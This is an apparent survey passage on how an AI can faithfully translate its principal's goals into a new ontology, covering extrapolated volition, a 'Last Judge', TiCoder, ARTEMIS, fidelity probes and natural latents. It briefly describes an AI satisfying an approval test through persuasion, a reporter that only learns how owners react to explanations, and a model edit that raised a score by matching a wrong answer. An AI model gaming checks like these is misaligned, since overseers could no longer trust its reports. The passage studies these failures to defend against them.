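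J. David Velleman objected in 1988 that facts have no single correct presentation. People can represent the same facts in words, pictures or diagrams, and may want different things as a result. This is a serious difficulty for an AI with a new ontology. A list of the positions of air molecules and a film of a shivering family could describe the same evening, and the AI's owner might react very differently to the two.

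David Sobel argued in 1994 that full information about a possible life has to include what it is like to live it, and that nobody could hold all such experiences in mind together. For example, a sheltered life feels the way it does partly because the person living it doesn't know the alternatives, and someone who has already sampled them can't experience that. A year later, Connie Rosati questioned whether the informed person would still be the same person in the way that matters. Taking in so much information might change someone's character so deeply that the original person would have no reason to defer to the informed one.

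These objections are strongest against the ideal of complete information. A homeowner can decide whether "21 °C or above" is what they asked for if they know about draughts, sunshine, stoves and a few other things, without knowing what every possible life is like. But if the principal has to learn a whole new ontology, Rosati's worry applies again, because someone who thinks as the AI does may no longer care about the things that led to the original request.

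An account of a person's good also addresses a different question from whether a translation of their goal is faithful. Lonnie asked for milk. An AI that brings him water may be doing him a favour, but "water" is not a faithful translation of "milk". Even a perfectly informed principal would have to judge whether the translated goal is what they asked for, rather than whether it would be better for them.

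### Extrapolated volition and its last judge

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies a similar idea to AI powerful enough to shape humanity's future. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B.

Yudkowsky offers several ways to describe what would be wrong with giving Fred box A. Fred would be happier with box B, he would later regret having chosen box A, he wanted "the box containing the diamond", and he would have chosen box B if he had known the facts. All of these descriptions favor box B, so Yudkowsky does not have to choose between them. But a homeowner who asked for a warm house might choose a cool one after learning that people sleep better in cool rooms. Their informed choice would then differ from what they had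 wanted when they asked.

On a larger scale, Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It should act where these extrapolated wishes agree. He intends this as a first step rather than a permanent government, and the extrapolated wishes could replace it with something else.

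Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person it came from. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need extended education and argument before agreeing. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

He considers whether anyone should check the result before it takes effect. The programmers could look at the predicted outcome, or they could appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at it and answer only yes or no. This would be the simplest form of a principal's approval, and the whole future would depend on it.

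Yudkowsky sees a difficulty with giving people of the past a veto over the future. Many Americans of 1800, including some who opposed slavery, would have been horrified by the America of 2000. A judge who rejected everything shocking would block real moral progress, but one determined to tolerate strange outcomes might accept a disaster. He leaves open whether a sound theory of safe AI would require a Last Judge, and warns that one would be difficult to set up safely.

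If the outcome depended on concepts that no one alive had, the judge's approval would also be only as reliable as someone's translation of the outcome into familiar terms.

### Defining a goal by an ideal verdict

Yudkowsky's proposal belongs to a family of approaches called indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines these as attempts to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a compact version. The utility of a possible world w is

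U(w) = "how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection".

An AI would then choose the action a that maximizes the expected value of U(w). The entry notes that this leaves open what it means to evaluate a world on the supposition that the AI does a. Even with a perfect judge of worlds, other parts of the goal would still need interpreting.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state such a goal with mathematical precision. Roughly, he described a mathematical model of a person who can deliberate for a very long time with enormous computing power, and defined the AI's goal as whatever utility function this person finally produces. He did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise statement of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

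A mathematical definition has an advantage when an ontology changes, because it does not depend on words such as "atom" or "warm". But the AI could not carry out the deliberation Christiano describes, so it would have to predict the result. Every proposal that appeals to an ideal verdict has this problem.

### The regress

Suppose an AI restates the goal G in its own ontology as T. To find out whether T is faithful, it asks whether a fully informed principal would approve T. No such person exists, so the AI has to predict the answer. But "a fully informed principal would approve T" is itself stated in the old concepts, like G, so the AI has to restate that sentence in its own ontology too before using it.

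The AI might interpret "fully informed" as "has heard my explanation" and "approve" as "say yes". T would then pass whenever the AI's explanation would persuade the principal to say yes. The designers clearly did not mean this, so someone needs to check the AI's interpretation of the test. If we check it by asking whether a fully informed principal would approve it, the AI must interpret that question as well, and so on without end. If we ask the actual principal instead, we rely on the same fallible judgments we hoped to improve on.

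Yudkowsky's later wiki entry, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, uses an especially demanding idealization, namely what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew. To know all that, they would presumably need the AI's concepts, so the AI would have to predict how someone with those concepts would understand a request made without them. That is very close to the original problem of translating the request.

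There may still be a fact about what an informed principal would say. The regress only means that endorsement cannot justify every step, so at some point we have to trust a translation for other reasons. This may be reasonable for some concepts. For example, an AI has seen many people say yes and no, and can check its concept of saying yes against those cases. "Fully informed" is much harder to translate because nobody has observed a fully informed person, so there are no examples to learn from.

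### One checkable step at a time

The best reply is to idealise much less. The heating system can predict what the owner would say if they knew about the back door, rather than if they knew everything. It predicts that they would reject "21 °C or above". It then tells them about the draught, or waits until they sit in it, and checks whether the prediction was right. The owner is now slightly better informed, and the system can repeat the process.

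On this approach, teaching replaces most of the guesswork. In the earlier example, the hosts want an AI to keep miasma out of their house. Before proposing to keep out viruses, the AI could show them that guests fall ill after sharing a room with a sick person, even when the air smells fresh. It could then let them look at microorganisms through a microscope, and later show them that some infections pass through filters that stop every organism they can see. They could check each new claim using what they had already learned. By the end, they could judge for themselves whether keeping out viruses achieves what they wanted from keeping out miasma.

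This answers much of the criticism of full information. The hosts change gradually and can object along the way, so they are more likely to recognise the final verdict as their own. The AI can also present the same facts in several ways and see whether the answer changes. The regress stops at each step because an actual person answers.

Teaching in small steps can still mislead people, because small errors can add up, as they do when an agent repeatedly restates its goal. The order of the lessons may also affect what the hosts conclude. Two teachers using different sequences of lessons could provide a useful check. If they led similar hosts to opposite conclusions, neither conclusion would deserve much trust.

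The method is also limited by what people can learn. Even world-class chess players failed to learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, although they had spent their lives on the game and had a clear standard of success. More time might have helped them. But when people can't learn a concept, the AI must go back to predicting an answer that it can't check.

The heating system could at least give predicted objections more weight than predicted approvals. Yudkowsky suggests that as an extrapolated wish becomes more distant, its weight as a reason to act should fall much faster than its weight as a reason not to. If the system predicts that a better-informed owner would object to its plan, it should stop and ask. If it predicts that they would approve something they cannot now understand, it should not proceed on that prediction alone. In the same paper, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about including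 this rule from the start, because it might make early mistakes harder to correct. For an AI that is only deciding whether it may act on a restated goal, the rule seems sensible, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a false approval.

A good record on short steps is only limited evidence that longer ones can be trusted. An AI that has correctly predicted the owner's reactions to new facts a hundred times may, like the human simulator, have learned only how the owner responds to explanations.

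## Checking a translation by cases and by structure

Other methods are easier for the principal than learning the AI's concepts. The AI can ask the principal to judge particular situations instead of a restated goal, or it can compare the two ontologies without consulting the principal.

Researchers have mostly developed methods of checking a translation against particular cases for use in software. As Lahiri puts it, "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". In software testing, an oracle is anything that supplies the right answer. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop both and return 1, 3, 4. The user can easily say which result they want, even if they would struggle to judge a formal statement of either rule.

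### How TiCoder narrows down the candidates

TiCoder, which Lahiri and other researchers introduced in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), turns this idea into a procedure. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe it in eight steps:

1. The user describes in English what a function should do.
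2. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests, each of which pairs an input with an output.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and records the results.
4. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
5. The user answers that the test should pass, that it should fail, or that the function is undefined for this input. In one version, a user who rejects a test also supplies the right output.
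6. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer. If the answer is "undefined", it discards none.
7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 until it reaches a set limit or runs out of tests.
8. It shows the user the approved tests and the remaining candidates, starting with those that pass the most tests.

To choose a test t, TiCoder counts the candidates that pass it, n⁺, and those that fail it, n⁻, and calculates

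score(t) = min(n⁺, n⁻) / max(n⁺, n⁻).

A test scores 1 if it splits the candidates evenly and 0 if every candidate passes it. In Lahiri's example, a user asks for the items that two lists share. TiCoder asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user says no, so TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, most programmers who saw an assertion with a similar mistake didn't notice it.

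Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method on 15 programmers. The study lists nine of them as academics, though Lahiri calls the group professional developers. Each participant did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Each task had five programs, only one of them correct, and participants had to say which one, if any, was right. One assistant listed all five. The other two first asked about two tests and, if the participant answered correctly, removed one or two of the faulty programs.

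Participants were right 40 percent of the time with the plain list, 84 percent after judging whether the tests should pass, and 64 percent after supplying the outputs themselves. The 64 percent result was not significantly better than the result with the list. Both versions of TiCoder reduced the mental effort people reported, and neither took significantly longer. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen tests that would expose some of the faults.

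One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. A heating system should therefore ask "Is this house warm?" without suggesting an answer. Its owner might make more mistakes this way, but a yes would be better evidence of what the owner thinks.

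If a user answers wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip a test when they are unsure.

They also ran TiCoder on standard programming problems with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one set, the first program GPT-4 offered was right 67 percent of the time. This rose to 82 percent after one answer from the simulated user and to 84 percent after five. For about one problem in eight, none of the model's 100 candidates was correct, so no answer could have helped. Similarly, if an AI has not generated a faithful translation of a goal, questions that only eliminate candidates cannot produce one.

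### Two translations of "warm"

Suppose the heating system is considering two translations of "keep the house warm":

- Translation A: hold the mean air temperature at 21 °C or above.
- Translation B: hold the mean air temperature at 21 °C or above, and keep cold draughts away from where people sit.

The table shows whether each translation counts the house as warm, and what the owner would say.

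| Situation | Translation A | Translation B | Owner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still evening, air at 22 °C | Warm | Warm | Warm | 0 |
| Still evening, air at 17 °C | Not warm | Not warm | Not warm | 0 |
| Mean of 21 °C, cold draught at the sofa | Warm | Not warm | Not warm | 1 |
| Air at 18 °C, bright sun and a hot stove | Not warm | Not warm | Warm | 0 |

The translations give different results only for the draughty evening, so the system asks the owner about that. It describes the temperature, the cold air coming in under the back door and the people shivering on the sofa. The owner says the house isn't warm, so the system discards translation A. Judging this case is much easier for the owner than judging the rule "21 °C or above", because they don't have to think of draughts themselves.

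The system is left with translation B, which is also unfaithful. It never asks about the sunny afternoon because both translations give the same wrong verdict there. A method that looks only for disagreements between candidates misses any mistake they all share.

Lahiri describes a check that can find some of these shared mistakes. Software takes an example with a correct output, changes the output, and tests whether the specification rejects it. This check revealed that a specification of shared items that expert reviewers had labelled "strong" would always accept an empty list, like the assertion in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment. The heating system could take the still evening that the owner called warm and raise the temperature to 35 °C. Translation B still counts the house as warm, so the system has another question to ask the owner. The check works only if someone chooses changes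 that resemble the mistakes an AI would make.

### ARTEMIS and the cost of asking fewer questions

*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to requirements for safety-critical systems. Its program, ARTEMIS, translates English requirements into temporal logic. It shows users traces, which are sequences of states a system might go through, and asks whether the requirement allows them. It chooses traces that some candidate specifications allow and others forbid.

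The main example is a requirement that a sensor reading above its limit "shall latch an autopilot pullup" when the pilot is not in control. The English leaves unclear when the pull-up should begin and how long it should last. ARTEMIS has a language model divide the requirement into parts and restate each one in a restricted form of English with an exact logical meaning. The user checks that the parts leave nothing out. ARTEMIS then asks the user about each part separately, so traces for the pull-up show only whether the autopilot is pulling up at each moment. Three answers from the user reduce the nine candidate translations of this part to one.

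An earlier program compared candidates in pairs and could need n − 1 traces to choose among n of them. ARTEMIS looks for a trace that eliminates as many candidates as possible whichever answer the user gives. If each answer eliminates half, the number of traces is about log₂ n, so 64 candidates need six traces instead of up to 63. An even split is not always possible. If no two candidates allow the same trace, rejecting a trace eliminates at most one of them.

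Mendoza and colleagues report translations 1.57 times as accurate as those of existing methods on five sets of real requirements, including some from aeronautics, health care and robotics. For requirements with more than ten candidates, ARTEMIS reduced the work of checking by a factor of 2.52 on average and 10.83 at most. Neither result measures how often people misjudge a trace.

That error rate matters more when there are fewer questions. Suppose a user judges each trace correctly 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance of judging all six correctly is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent, and a single mistake eliminates the right candidate. An AI choosing its goal should therefore ask more questions than it needs and cover each important distinction more than once. For example, after asking about the draught at the back door, the heating system could ask about an evening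 when someone has left a window open.

### Cases that nobody can judge

If the owner cannot judge a situation, they have to skip the question, and no number of answers about other situations can distinguish between candidates that differ only on that one. The two reporters in the vault example likewise agree on every case that people can check.

The vault's owner could easily judge a theft hidden by a hacked camera if the AI described it, but the AI would first have to translate its own representation of the theft correctly. TiCoder and ARTEMIS largely avoid this problem because the user and the software work from the same lists of numbers or named variables.

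### Testing a description against what a program does

The AI's description of its goal may also be wrong. If the heating system tells the owner that it will prevent draughts but its controller ignores them, the owner may select the right description and still get draughts. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026) test, without asking a user, whether a description matches a program.

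When companies replace old software, engineers often write a description of what the old program does and build the new one from it. The method tests that description with fidelity probes, which are questions about the program's behavior whose answers come from the code. A language model answers each question from the description alone, and in a separate step a model compares the two answers. Suppose the code gives a 15 percent discount on an order of exactly 1,000 and an extra discount to premium customers. A description that lists 20 percent for that order contradicts the code, and one that omits the premium discount has a gap. Fidelity is the share of probes on which the answers agree.

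A language model then revises the description to correct the failures, and the researchers score the new version on questions withheld from the model. On 15 programs from a public credit-card application, seven revisions raised fidelity from 0.587 to 0.885. When the model revised by rereading the code, without probes, fidelity reached only 0.817.

Each revision also spoils some answers that were right. If π is the share of failures that a revision repairs and r is the share of correct answers that it spoils, fidelity changes from F to

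F′ = (1 − r)F + π(1 − F).

Repairs and new errors balance when F = π / (π + r). If both rates stayed constant and r were above zero, fidelity would level off below 1. In the final revision, the model repaired 21 answers and spoiled 21.

Human reviewers found errors at several stages. An expert using AI-drafted assessments checked a sample against the code. The expert found that 119 of 120 reference answers were right, but that five of the 30 edits had introduced false claims. The model's verdicts were right in 93 of 120 cases for the original descriptions and 109 of 120 for the final ones. In a later test, five specialists reviewed 24 defects the method had reported. A majority upheld 15 and rejected seven, and the panel tied on two. The specialists often disagreed about whether a new system needed to keep the old one's screens and menus.

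Before one harmful edit, the description correctly stated that leaving the administrators' menu took the user to the sign-on screen. The probe's reference answer wrongly had the user returning to an earlier screen. The model changed the description to match, and the score rose because the answers now agreed. Erata and colleagues accept that high fidelity does not certify that a description and a program are equivalent.

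An AI could use such probes to check that the sentence it shows the owner describes what its controller will do. It might also use them to compare an old goal with a new one. If the bay owner's agent still had its original goal, someone could derive questions from it, such as whether the agent should protect a seal from hunters, and check whether the restated goal implied the same answers. This would catch the switch to piscis without asking the owner. But the comparison assumes that the old goal is correct, just as Erata and colleagues assume that the old code is correct. If the programmers had mistakenly left seals out of the original goal, a new goal with the same omission would pass. It would also be impossible to derive questions about carbon-14 from a goal whose ontology contains no neutrons.

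### When a concept is certain to carry over

Another way to spare the principal is to prove that the AI's ontology must contain the principal's concept. Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which this is possible. They consider two agents who model the same world, Alice and Bob, who here can be the principal and the AI. Each agent has a latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob, which it infers instead of observing directly. Both agents can observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated regions of a gas.

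The guarantee rests on three conditions:

- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. If Mᴬ and Mᴮ are their models, P[X₁, X₂ | Mᴬ] = P[X₁, X₂ | Mᴮ].
- Mediation: each agent's latent variable explains everything that connects the two parts. Once an agent knows its value, observing one part reveals nothing more about the other, so P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] P[X₂ | Λ].
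- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Alice's latent variable, so Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural. We can find the temperature by measuring either of two regions of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the detailed motion of the molecules in the other.

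Their theorem assumes agreement on observables, and mediation for both agents. Alice can then be sure that

Λᴬ = g(Λᴮ)

for some function g, whichever latent variable Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is natural. In words, Bob's variable always contains enough information to work out Alice's.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Given Bob's latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But redundancy makes them always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if both are constant given Bob's latent variable. Bob's latent variable therefore determines Alice's. Conversely, suppose that any latent variable Bob could use determines Alice's. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

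For a natural concept, g can replace de Blanc's φ. If the principal's utility depends only on Λᴬ, the AI can calculate that utility from Λᴮ. The theorem shows that g exists, but the AI still has to find it.

The result also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits of information and redundancy by at most ε₂, then on average Bob lacks at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits about Alice's variable. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Alice's concept is whether the first batch came up mostly heads, and Bob's is the coin's bias. The two batches usually have the same majority, and Bob lacks at most about 0.12 bits on average, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. But a translation that is good on average can still be very poor in borderline cases. Most of Bob's uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins, where knowing the bias hardly helps him tell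 whether the first batch came up mostly heads.

### Goals that may not meet the conditions

Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents do not always exist. A goal that does not meet the conditions for a natural latent may still have a faithful translation, but the theorem does not guarantee one.

Information about diamond is probably highly redundant, because almost any piece of a diamond reveals the same crystal structure. Even the mean air temperature of a house is less redundant. In a draughty house, a thermometer in the bedroom does not show how cold the kitchen is, so redundancy fails on the evenings when the owner is likely to complain. Comfort is less redundant still, since it depends on one person's clothes and activity, which may leave no trace elsewhere in the house.

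Goals about people's intentions often lack redundancy too. If someone makes a promise without witnesses, their own memory may be the only record of what they promised. Parents who want their children to make up their own minds care about how the children reach their decisions, which two separate observations may not reveal. Fairness raises a different problem, because two relatives can agree about every detail of how a family divided an inheritance and still disagree about whether the division was fair. In that case, the observable facts do not determine a shared concept of fairness for the AI to recover.

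Agreement on observables may fail when the AI knows more than the principal. After a thief hacks the camera, the owner and the AI will make different predictions about what someone would find on the pedestal. The condition covers only the two chosen parts of the world, so it may be possible to choose other parts on which the owner and the AI agree. But the principal most wants a guarantee in situations that the AI understands better.

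### Finding the concept the principal meant

Even when a concept carries over perfectly, it may not be the one the principal meant. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. An agent could match the bay owner's "fish" to the wrong concept. Animals in piscis share so much anatomy that many parts of the body reveal the group, so piscis may well be close to natural. The older concept, which groups seals and whales with cod, seems less natural. An agent that searched its ontology for the natural concept nearest to "fish" could find piscis, translate it exactly, and leave the seals unprotected.

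A question about a seal would expose the mistake, so asking the principal to approve cases can catch errors that the structural method misses. Structure can also reduce the number of cases the principal has to judge. Wentworth and Lorell observe that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. If structural evidence left an AI with eight possible meanings of "fish", three well-chosen questions might be enough to select one.

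This works only if the owner's meaning is among the eight. If the AI had already excluded every concept that covers seals, the owner's answer that seals count would eliminate all the candidates. The AI should then look for more candidates, including less natural ones, instead of asking the owner to reconsider.
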